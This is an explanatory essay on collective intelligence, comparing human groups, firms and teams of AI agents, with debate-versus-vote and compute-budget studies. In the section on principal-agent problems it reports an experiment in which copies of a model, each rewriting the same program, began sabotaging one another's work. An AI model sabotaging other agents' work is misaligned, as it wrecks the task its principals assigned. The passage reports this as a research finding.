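In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested whether groups that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, as individuals do on mental tests. They put 699 people into groups of two to five, who solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated. A single statistical factor explained more than 40% of the variation in the groups' scores and predicted how well they did on a harder task afterwards. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (about 0.15) and with the intelligence of the cleverest member (about 0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if no one dominated the conversation.

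The most disputed claim is the weak link with individual ability. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups. Equal turn-taking made no difference. Riedl and colleagues (2021), a team that includes Woolley, then pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They found the common factor again and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. It seems fairly likely that some groups are generally better than others, but much less certain that this has little to do with how clever their members are.

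Even if Woolley and colleagues are right on both points, the factor only compares groups with one another. The group with the highest collective intelligence in the experiment could still do worse than its members would have done separately. Groups can also fail to use what their members know, since hidden-profile experiments have shown that people tend to discuss facts that everyone already has.

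### Small and large teams in science

Scientific teams differ in the kind of work they produce as well as the amount. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each one by how later work cited it:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number that cite both, and *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point. A negative score means researchers who cited the paper mostly also cited the work it built on.

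Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Small teams drew on older and less popular ideas, and recognition for their work, if it came, took longer. Large teams tended to extend recent, well-known results. The same people also produced less disruptive work when they moved into larger teams, so differences between the people who choose small and large teams don't fully explain the pattern.

Splitting up a large team would not necessarily make a laboratory's work more disruptive. Scientists choose a team's size partly to suit the project, and testing a famous theory with a huge detector needs many people and will rarely overturn the theory. The score also depends on citation habits, because a long reference list gives later papers more chances to cite one of the references, which pushes *D* down whatever the original paper contains. A field also needs both kinds of work, since a new idea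 is of limited use until somebody develops it.

### Firms and their layers of management

Large manufacturing firms are usually more productive than small ones, which is evidence that growth does not always reduce output per head. Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta (2013), in *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity*, estimated that output per worker in American manufacturing industries was about 50% higher than it would be if firms' shares of the workforce were unrelated to their productivity.

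Large firms are more productive partly because productive firms win customers and grow, though size may also raise productivity. They also tend to have more machinery per worker and can spread fixed costs such as design over more sales. An open-source project doesn't automatically get any of these things when it gains a hundred volunteers. A manager therefore can't tell from comparing large firms with small ones how simply hiring more people would change output per head.

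*A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) discusses evidence that large firms get fewer patents and innovations per dollar of research than small ones. This could happen even if their researchers are just as good. A firm that sells a million cars gains more from a small improvement than one that sells a thousand, so it can profitably fund less promising projects, which lower its average.

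Growth also adds layers of management. In the modular organisation of 500 people, a message between two workers in different divisions can pass through seven conversations, with three to reach the top, one across and three down. If each retelling preserves 90% of what matters, less than half of it arrives. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that these losses accumulate with each layer and limit how large a firm can profitably become.

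Some of the loss is unavoidable. If a manager passed on everything that five people told her, her own boss would have no time for anything else, so she has to summarise, often without knowing which details will matter. People also soften bad news for those who control their careers. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a flight. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000.

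A firm can shorten the route information travels by letting the people who have it make the decision. But then teams may make conflicting decisions, which somebody has to spend time reconciling.

### What bureaucracies get in return

Hannan and Freeman (1984) argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* that organisations survive largely because they are reliable and accountable, even when a looser group could do a particular job more cheaply. A hospital's written procedures let the night staff continue a treatment the day staff began, and its records let an outsider work out who approved a drug and why. These benefits depend on the organisation working in much the same way from day to day, which also makes it slow to change and is another reason firms seldom redesign themselves.

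Output per head leaves out most of this value. Suppose a clerk at a bank misses an error in one of every hundred payments, and the bank hires a second clerk to check them all. Payments per clerk fall by half, but if the two clerks make mistakes independently, an error gets past both in only one payment in ten thousand. The bank may consider the second clerk well worth the wage, although a productivity study would count the drop in payments per clerk as process loss.

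Finally, some jobs are too big for one person, however long they have. Latane and colleagues called social loafing a disease but didn't recommend abolishing groups, because groups achieve many things that individuals can't. On Ringelmann's figures, neither a typical person nor a typical trio could move a load that takes 200 kg of force, but eight people could, even at 49% efficiency.

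## How do copies of an AI model differ from employees?

A developer that needs another AI agent can run another copy of the model and only has to pay for the computing it uses. To add an engineer, a firm has to find one, outbid other employers, spend months teaching them how the firm works, and then hope they stay. However, a new copy will probably have much the same ideas as the existing ones.

### Copies on demand

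Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a developer can copy an AI system's memory as well as its trained model. If an agent has spent two days learning its way around a large program, the developer can save its state and start fifty agents that all have that experience. The developer can also pause an agent for a month or return it to the state it was in before it made a mistake, and an employer can't do any of these things with a person.

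The economist Phil Trammell makes a similar argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). New copies can start with identical parameters and the same input text, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of schooling. He argues that switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. He adds that AI models presumably won't leave to start a competitor.

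The number of copies depends on the hardware. A developer that has just trained a model has a great deal of it, because training takes far more computing than running one copy. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post by a writer who goes by devrandom, estimates the number for Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One of these chips can generate about 2,000 tokens per second in total. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, the cluster can run

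$$\frac{24{,}000 \times 2{,}000}{40} = 1.2 \text{ million copies.}$$

Each copy writes about 30 English words (40 tokens) a second, roughly twenty times as fast as a good typist. The copies also work 168 hours a week, so together they work as many hours as five million people on 40-hour weeks.

These chips are no longer new, but the estimate depends less on the chips than it seems to. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computing as generating one, so a cluster can write tokens about three times as fast as it could train on them. Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. If a cluster got through that many in 30 days (2.6 million seconds), it could afterwards run

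$$\frac{3 \times 15 \text{ trillion}}{2.6 \text{ million} \times 40} \approx 430{,}000 \text{ copies.}$$

Model size doesn't appear in this formula because a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much computation both to train and to run. Both estimates are probably too high for agents on long projects, since each agent's history takes up memory on the chips. Models also often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act, so a model that writes twenty times as fast as a person won't necessarily finish the work twenty times as fast.

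A developer can also use specialised hardware to speed up each copy. devrandom mentions a chip that produced 300 tokens per second for a single copy of a model this size, 7.5 times the assumed speed. The extra speed helps with steps of a task that must be done one after another, where adding copies is useless.

A reader of the post objected that the world already has eight billion human minds, so it isn't obvious why another million or so would change much. devrandom replied that people are badly organised and busy keeping civilisation going, whereas the copies could all work on AI research. How much a million copies achieve therefore depends heavily on how well they can be organised.

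### A firm run by a single mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes one way to organise copies of an AI model in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes future models that can do almost anything a person can, and is 25% sure his description is roughly right.

The firm Patel describes would first copy its best people. If Google had an AI as good as one of its star engineers, it could run a million copies, each with the judgement and unwritten know-how that firms usually lose when someone leaves. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and give each copy a different project. Copying would change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't supervise the whole company, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers and filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing the managers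 with copies of an AI version of Pichai that could review every code change and answer every customer.

A central model, "mega-Sundar", sits above the copies and learns from everything they see. It sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned, so the company acts more like a single mind. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for deep hierarchies, so less information would be lost between layers.

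A developer can paste the notes of several AI agents into one agent's context, but an employer can't combine several employees' memories in one person. Pooling information this way can greatly improve decisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running its other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

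This takes a lot of computing when there are many copies. Google has about 200,000 employees in Patel's account. If mega-Sundar had that many copies writing 40 tokens per second each, they would produce about 690 billion tokens a day, and in about three weeks would write as much text as Llama 3 was trained on. Training a central model of the same size on all this text would take about three times as much computing as writing it, and a larger model would need more.

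In practice, the central model would have to learn from a selection of its copies' experience. Patel expects it to use summaries and direct edits to its parameters as well as ordinary training. But the summaries would lose details, as a human manager's do. Anthropic notes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it.

Some compression of the messages between AIs may even be useful. Patel suggests that firms might want their AIs to keep communicating in short messages because this forces them to turn information into insight. Genewein and colleagues report a related argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who thinks people developed rich mental models of the world partly because they can exchange so little information.

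Another difficulty is merging what the copies have learned. In the comments on devrandom's post, one reader argued that a developer can't train a million copies separately and then combine them into one model that is equally good at all million tasks. Training a model further on one task tends to make it slightly worse at others. Another reader replied that developers already combine updates from thousands of chips whenever they train a large model. That reader proposed that the copies send occasional surprising examples from their normal work to a central cluster, which would keep training the model and send every copy the new version within hours. This is plausible for copies that do similar work, but it doesn't answer the first reader's objection, because updates from very different tasks can conflict.

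Patel also says that his firm would have no principal-agent problem, the tendency of employees to pursue their own interests instead of the company's. Copies don't have careers to protect, but having the same parameters doesn't guarantee that they cooperate when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about the other copies. With every model it tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work.

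The problem may also reappear between the firm's AI executives and its shareholders. Patel expects the executives to know everything about the company while the shareholders know as little as they do now. He also thinks that even a well-coordinated firm needs profits and losses to show when its plans no longer match reality. A company that follows one mind's plan throughout would also repeat that mind's mistakes in every part of its work.

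### A society of agents instead

Evans and colleagues trace past leaps in intelligence to new forms of social organisation, and they think it is a mistake to picture AI as a single giant mind. They find the same pattern even inside individual models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generate debates between several perspectives before answering, although nobody trained them to, and that this helps explain why the models do well on hard problems.

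They expect agents to organise themselves in a similar way. An agent with a difficult task could split into copies, give each a part and recombine the results, and any copy that got stuck could create a group of its own. Defined roles would hold these agents together. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those positions.

A courtroom is a useful analogy for organising agents, but it may work less well when the same model fills every role. A jury is valuable because it may notice something the lawyers missed, but it may be less likely to do so if it runs on the same model as they do. If one model already debates with itself, more copies may also add less to the debate than more people would.

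Genewein and colleagues describe groups of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and recursive self-improvement. As a concrete standard, they suggest that a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years using 2010 technology. It should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They consider both centrally directed groups and markets in which agents trade services, and think each might suit different circumstances.

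Genewein and colleagues write that human organisations seem to gain collective intelligence from two main sources: many people working in parallel, and specialists who can do things together that similar people couldn't. Copies of an AI model provide plenty of parallel work, but Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far a group of identical models can provide the benefits of specialisation. In current systems, specialisation often means giving a general-purpose model different instructions, and most of the gains come from doing more work at once.

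Petter Holme, who studies networks, is more sceptical. Replying to Evans and colleagues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he says that groups also produce collective stupidity, and cites diminishing returns to academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Perhaps collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, in which case societies of agents would get stuck about where human society is.

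Holme offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim to have evidence for it. His stronger argument is that people should stop reasoning from analogies with human society, including his own, because AI systems may develop in ways that make the comparison useless. Researchers can measure some properties of agent groups directly, such as how often copies make the same mistakes.

### Why a vote needs independent errors

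The classic jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet describes when consulting more people improves a decision. An odd number of jurors vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and they err independently, so learning that one juror is wrong gives no information about the others. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if *p* is above one half and falls towards zero if *p* is below one half.

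The theorem works because luck averages out. The share of jurors who vote correctly is *p* on average, and it typically misses *p* by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If 101 jurors each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the share who are right typically differs from 60% by about 5 percentage points. The majority is wrong only if that share falls more than 10 points, about twice the typical difference, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

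Copies of a model break the independence assumption even if they never communicate. A vote among them finds the answer the model gives most often, which is not always correct. Suppose a model is right three times out of four on 70% of questions, but only one time in four on the other 30%, which involve some gap in its training. Each copy scores 60% overall. A vote among thousands of copies gets almost all of the first group right and almost all of the second group wrong, so its score never exceeds 70%.

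The effective team size measures how much information such a group loses. Bertalanič and Fortuna take the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Let *X*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if agent *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' results. If ρ is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the group's average adds up *N* individual variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances:

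$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

A team of *N*<sub>eff</sub> independent agents would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3, the effective size is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Ten agents with that correlation already have an effective size of 2.7, so the other 90 together add the equivalent of just over half an independent agent. Even with a million agents, the effective size can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

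Correlation between agents makes voting much less accurate. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a vote among 100 independent agents is right about 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, that falls to 64%, according to an approximation that Bertalanič and Fortuna use.

The formula applies when agents answer the same question and somebody counts or averages the answers. It doesn't apply when agents do different tasks, so a hundred agents that each translate a different chapter of a book still translate a hundred chapters. It also doesn't apply when a verifier picks the answer, but similarity between agents is still a disadvantage then, because the verifier can't pick an approach that none of them thought of.

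### Thirty copies in a debate

The correlation between agents could fall as a team grows, in which case the loss would be smaller. Bertalanič and Fortuna allow for this by writing the correlation as *cN*<sup>−β</sup>, which turns the formula into

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{1}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}.$$

The constant *c* reflects how alike the agents are, and β says how quickly the correlation falls as the team grows:

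- If β is 0, the correlation stays the same and the effective size can't exceed 1/*c*.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly relative to the number of agents.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Increasing β slightly can matter more than reducing *c* a lot. With *c* at 0.3 and β at 0.5, 100 agents would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones instead of 3.3.

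These numbers come from teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small open models such as Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were 724 hard exam questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, all multiple-choice, and 1,017 arithmetic problems that required a number. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, the agent saw the other agents' answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, it saw its own previous answer, presented as a colleague's. In a placebo condition, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

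Their main measure of effective size is the variety of the final answers. It is 1 if all the agents agree and 30 if 30 agents all give different answers. For 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Task | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| Science questions | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| Arithmetic problems | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

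Thirty debating agents therefore gave hardly more variety than one agent. Bertalanič and Fortuna explain this with a simple model of conformity. If each message that repeats the majority's answer has a probability α of converting a dissenter, reading messages from *k* colleagues in each of τ rounds leaves about (1 − α)<sup>*k*τ</sup> of the original disagreement. If α is 2%, two rounds with 29 colleagues remove about 70% of it. In the model, reading two colleagues for four rounds also has the same effect as reading four colleagues for two rounds, and teams with these schedules did reach similar levels of agreement.

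Removing the colleagues' messages was the only change that clearly raised β, and only on the arithmetic problems, where it rose from almost 0 to about 0.25. Much of the extra variety there came from agents giving different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated β from whether agents were right instead of which answer they gave, it stayed near 0 in every condition. By that measure, any number of agents would be equivalent to at most about 1.1 independent ones in the arithmetic debates, or about 1.4 without colleagues' messages.

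Mixing models from three companies lowered *c* but left β at about 0. The estimated ceiling on the variety of answers rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on the exam questions and from 1.7 to 2.9 on the arithmetic. A ceiling therefore remained, although the paper's abstract describes the result as escaping the hard ceiling. The gain was small because models from different companies are also alike. Agents using the same company's model had an average agreement score of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for agents using different companies' models, on Bertalanič and Fortuna's scale, where 1 means full agreement.

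Low variety isn't always bad, because agents that are always right also always agree. It is more worrying when they agree on a wrong answer. On the science questions, all 30 agents did this 48% of the time after a debate and 11% of the time after unrelated messages. The correlation between agents' results was already above 0.9 on both sets of multiple-choice questions before they exchanged any messages, so conversation wasn't the only cause of the similarity.

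These numbers probably make AI teams look more uniform than they have to be. The experiments used only one setting for how randomly a model chooses its words, and that setting makes the choice less random. The agents also had no tools and no division of labour, and most of them ran on small models. But more capable models weren't more varied. A larger version of Qwen had a higher *c* on all three tasks, which is expected if better models agree on the right answer more often.

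Bertalanič and Fortuna also fit the formula to human groups and get correlations of 0.02 to 0.35, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for debating agents. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, because the human figures include how hard people pulled a rope and how loudly they shouted, while the AI figures describe how varied the answers were. A better test would give people and agents the same questions.

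Anthropic has seen similar conformity in more recent agents doing open-ended work. It asked 30 agents to build a game together, and 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group had to make something impressive, more than half chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could have told each other their plans, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

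Copies can also cause problems when they all make the same reasonable choice. In one experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. Without another way to coordinate, each started checking for a free slot many times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Agents in a repeated game that rewards cooperation all betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

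Anthropic doesn't report how people would have behaved in these situations. Thirty programmers from the same course might also choose similar names. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. It still expects them to be more alike than people in the same situation.

### Making the copies differ

Trammell agrees that today's copies are much less diverse than people and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he doesn't think the limitation is permanent, because developers can change a neural network much more freely than anyone can change a brain. With enough investment in further training, he thinks AI teams should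 eventually become more diverse than human ones.

This seems possible, although Trammell doesn't estimate when it might happen or what it would cost. It could increase the effective team size. Suppose the developer replaces the 100 agents, which have a correlation of 0.3, with ten copies each of ten differently trained versions. Copies of the same version still have a correlation of 0.3. If agents from different versions have a correlation of 0.1, the effective size rises from 3.3 to 7.9. If the errors of different versions are independent, it rises to 27.

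A reader of devrandom's post argued that a model trained only on DNA sequences would predict DNA better than an equally large model trained on DNA and computer code, so a million identical copies waste some of their potential. But retraining copies as specialists also gives up some of the convenience of having identical workers, because an update made for one specialist may not work in another. A developer with ten versions has to maintain ten models, and can spread an improvement automatically only among copies of the same version.

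Much of the variety among employees arises without planning, because they grew up in different places and learned from different teachers. A developer has to create variety among copies of a model deliberately, then check that the copies are wrong about different questions, since only this raises the effective team size. Making their word choices more random, for example, easily produces different answers, but the copies may still be wrong about the same questions.

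## Does communication between agents help when the computing budget is held equal?

When all the agents have read the same material, talking to each other usually helps little or not at all compared with using the same amount of computing to work separately. Most of the evidence comes from question-answering benchmarks, where a majority vote is an easy alternative to discussion. Groups have done better on some tasks that can be split into parts, and communication matters most when each agent has facts that the others lack.

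### What a debate adds to a vote

The five-agent debates in *Debate or Vote* beat a single attempt on average but lost to a vote over the same agents' opening answers. If that vote stands in for the best that the agents could have done apart, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's figures split the debates' gain like this:

$$\underbrace{0.045}_{\text{apparent gain}} = \underbrace{-0.031}_{\text{coordination}} + \underbrace{0.076}_{\text{extra computing}}$$

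Making five attempts added 7.6 points, and discussing them removed 3.1 of those points. The vote also used less computation than the debate, which had to generate the same five opening answers before the discussion could start.

Results varied widely around the average. One of the 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B on simple arithmetic, accounts for just over half of the total loss. The model got 81% of the problems right in a single attempt, 99% with a vote and only 76% after a debate. Debate beat the vote in six pairings, by less than 3 points each time, but the debates used more tokens, so those wins don't show that communication helps with an equal computing budget. For both models, the average score was lower after three rounds of debate than after two, and lower still after five.

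*Debate or Vote* explains this with a simple model of how agents respond to each other's answers. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. It then adds one to an answer's weight for each other agent that chose it. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4. If it reads five answers from agents with the same weights, on average three are right and two are wrong. Its weights become 9 and 6, so the right answer still has 60% of the total. A particular debate can make the agents more or less likely to answer correctly, but on average their chance of being right doesn't change. Their answers do become more alike, which makes a vote among them less useful.

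The model assumes that agents count their colleagues' answers without judging the arguments. If correct arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones, debate can raise accuracy, and *Debate or Vote* reports better results from debates that gave correct answers more influence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out when this happens. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share *p* of the agents are right, one round changes that share by

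$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is positive only if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, the threshold is 67%. Agents that start at 60% improve, while agents that start at 80% get worse. Even the agents that improve may do worse than a vote over their opening answers, because the vote benefits from their independence.

### One agent with the whole thinking budget

A developer can instead use a group's computing budget to let one agent think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that this should usually work at least as well as dividing the budget among several agents.

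The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that reworking evidence can't add information about the answer. If one agent reads a file and sends another agent a summary, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the file does. An agent with the whole file could always write the same summary and answer from that, so the best possible answer from the file is at least as good as the best possible answer from the summary.

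The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context (all the text it has in front of it). Real models miss facts in long documents and perform worse when given irrelevant text. The theorem also ignores the work that a message can save. For example, a large number contains all the information about its own factors, but finding them can take a long time, so a message that lists them spares the recipient that computation.

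Tran and Kiela tested the prediction with four models on questions that require several linked facts. They compared one agent with five kinds of group. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, a chain of workers handled one step each, and a final agent combined their results. Every arrangement had the same limit on thinking tokens, which excludes the question and the final answer. The average scores across all models and both sets of questions were:

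| Thinking budget (tokens) | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The groups clearly won at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say this budget was too small for either side to reason usefully. A single agent led on average at every larger budget, although the debate came within a point of it at 5,000 tokens.

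The result varied by model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, debate beat the ordinary single agent by 3 to 5 points on the harder questions at every budget from 500 tokens up. Telling the single agent to look for ambiguities before answering closed most of that gap at three of the five budgets.

The agents also didn't have to use their whole budget. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent typically produced fewer than 300 tokens of visible thinking, while the sequential team produced about 500. This strengthens the case for the single agent where it won, since it seems to have won with less thinking. It also means that the Gemini results compare equal budgets less exactly than the table suggests.

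Tran and Kiela then damaged the text to see what happens when an agent can't use its context well. The single agent led when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, but when they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The experiment supports the explanation, but few real documents are 70% corrupted, so it is weaker evidence of how often groups would benefit in practice. The tests also involved no tools, so they don't show what happens when agents can search for new evidence or run code.

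### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* also checks how often results change when groups are compared with a stronger baseline. It collects 516 group configurations from nine studies, including *Debate or Vote* and Tran and Kiela's experiments. In 123 comparisons, the group beat a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline that used repeated samples, such as a vote. In 53 of these, the group did not beat that second baseline.

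Groups scored 4.2 points lower on average when compared against repeated samples or a matched budget, and they did no better in 74% of comparisons. They were clearly ahead in 35 of 474 comparisons and clearly behind in 171, by his rough test of statistical significance. The average shortfall was only 1.2 points in the two studies that actually matched a resource such as thinking tokens.

These averages are a poor guide to how often groups help in general. The audit has one author, who chose the first five studies without a systematic search. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Most of the tasks were question answering. The audit includes 18 comparisons by Kim and colleagues on programming and computer-terminal tasks, but not their financial tasks, where groups did much better. His statistical estimates are compatible with a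 new study favouring groups. The audit is much stronger evidence that weak baselines have exaggerated the benefits of collaboration.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. Five copies debated for three rounds, used 19,571 tokens per question and scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 separate answers used 13,982 tokens per question and scored 58.1%, but the difference in scores is too small to rule out chance. In a placebo debate, the agents received messages about unrelated questions and still scored 55.0%, so the relevant content of the messages seems to have added less than 2 points.

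Debate also made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

### Where groups came out ahead

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, got a more favourable result on MMLU-Pro with Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the same model. Besides debate, they tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies answer a question, then each copy reads all the answers and writes a better one. After a few such layers, a final copy writes the group's answer. With up to about 20 times the computing of a single attempt, the best settings scored:

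- 64.3% for a single attempt
- 68.7% for a vote over ten answers
- 70.0% for a debate among four agents
- 71.4% for a mixture of five agents with four layers

Mixture-of-agents configurations also made up most of the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration beat on accuracy without a larger budget. Voting stopped improving at about ten answers, so more votes probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

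These gains are small relative to the uncertainty. Wunderlich and colleagues used 1,000 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. They also picked the best settings using the same questions on which they report scores. This favours the groups slightly, because debate and mixture-of-agents each had two settings to vary, while voting had only one.

It may also matter that they measured the budget by estimated running time. By their formulas, the 70B model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted both kinds of token equally, which makes a group appear to use more computing if its members read a lot of each other's answers. This may partly explain why mixture-of-agents trailed voting by 7.2 points in his experiment, although he also used a smaller model and only two layers.

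The same experiments are evidence against the idea that organisation can make up for cheap models. No arrangement of the 8B model reached 53%, even when it used more computing than a single attempt by the 70B model, which scored 64.3%. Using the 70B model only for the final answer barely helped, because it couldn't recover good reasoning that the 8B workers hadn't produced. That mixture scored 52.9%, while one with 70B workers and an 8B final agent scored 69.6%.

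Kim and colleagues studied tasks where agents use tools and respond to the results. They ran 260 configurations of single agents and groups with the same instructions, tools and computing budget. Groups did best on financial analysis, which agents can divide between them. An orchestrator with workers scored 80.8% higher than one agent on this task, a relative change that would raise a score of 20% to about 36%. Peers without a leader did 9.2% better than one agent at web browsing.

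Every kind of group did worse on a planning task set in a game, with relative losses of 39% to 70%. Each step in such a plan changes what is possible at the next, so the work is hard to divide. Agents that never communicated lost the most, which suggests the main problem was that splitting a fixed budget left each agent with too little computing to follow a long chain of steps. Communication may have recovered some of the loss.

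Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of a task. This fits the threshold in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model of debate, since a strong agent has more correct work to lose. The finding also suggests that groups could lose their advantage on today's tasks as models improve, though developers would presumably then use groups on harder ones. The 45% figure is an average pattern, so it is only a rough boundary. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the task configurations they held back to test it.

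Sharing partial results is most valuable when agents can check them. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using several agents to write programs and prove that the programs meet their specifications. Lean, a proof checker, checks whether each proof is valid. In the first, each agent works alone, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, and the system succeeds if any agent does. In the second, the system splits the proof into parts and gives each to a different agent. An agent that finds its part impossible to prove can ask for a change to the program, and the system keeps any finished proofs that still apply.

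On the Verina benchmark, the independent attempts won with three of the four leading models:

| Model | Independent attempts | Shared proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The groups did worse than the independent attempts even though they could make up to 1,024 model calls per problem, compared with 512. The Gemini group's small lead in the table could come from the extra calls, but Gloeckle and colleagues report that it also did better when success rates were compared across a range of budgets.

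Sharing did let agents use more computing before it was better to start again. On a second benchmark, a single GPT-5 agent could use about 22 calls before a fresh attempt became the better option. A group working on a shared proof could use about 1,200 calls before it was better to start a second group. Using the shared approach, 357 Claude Opus 4.5 agents also verified Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that is hard to prove correct. People had first divided the algorithm into three smaller routines, so the agents didn't work out the whole division of labour themselves.

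### When members hold different facts

In these question-answering tests, every agent starts with the same evidence. Psychologists have studied groups whose members start with different evidence, using tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the group as a whole has enough information to find the best option, but no single member does. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in a 1985 experiment in which groups of students chose between candidates for student-body president.

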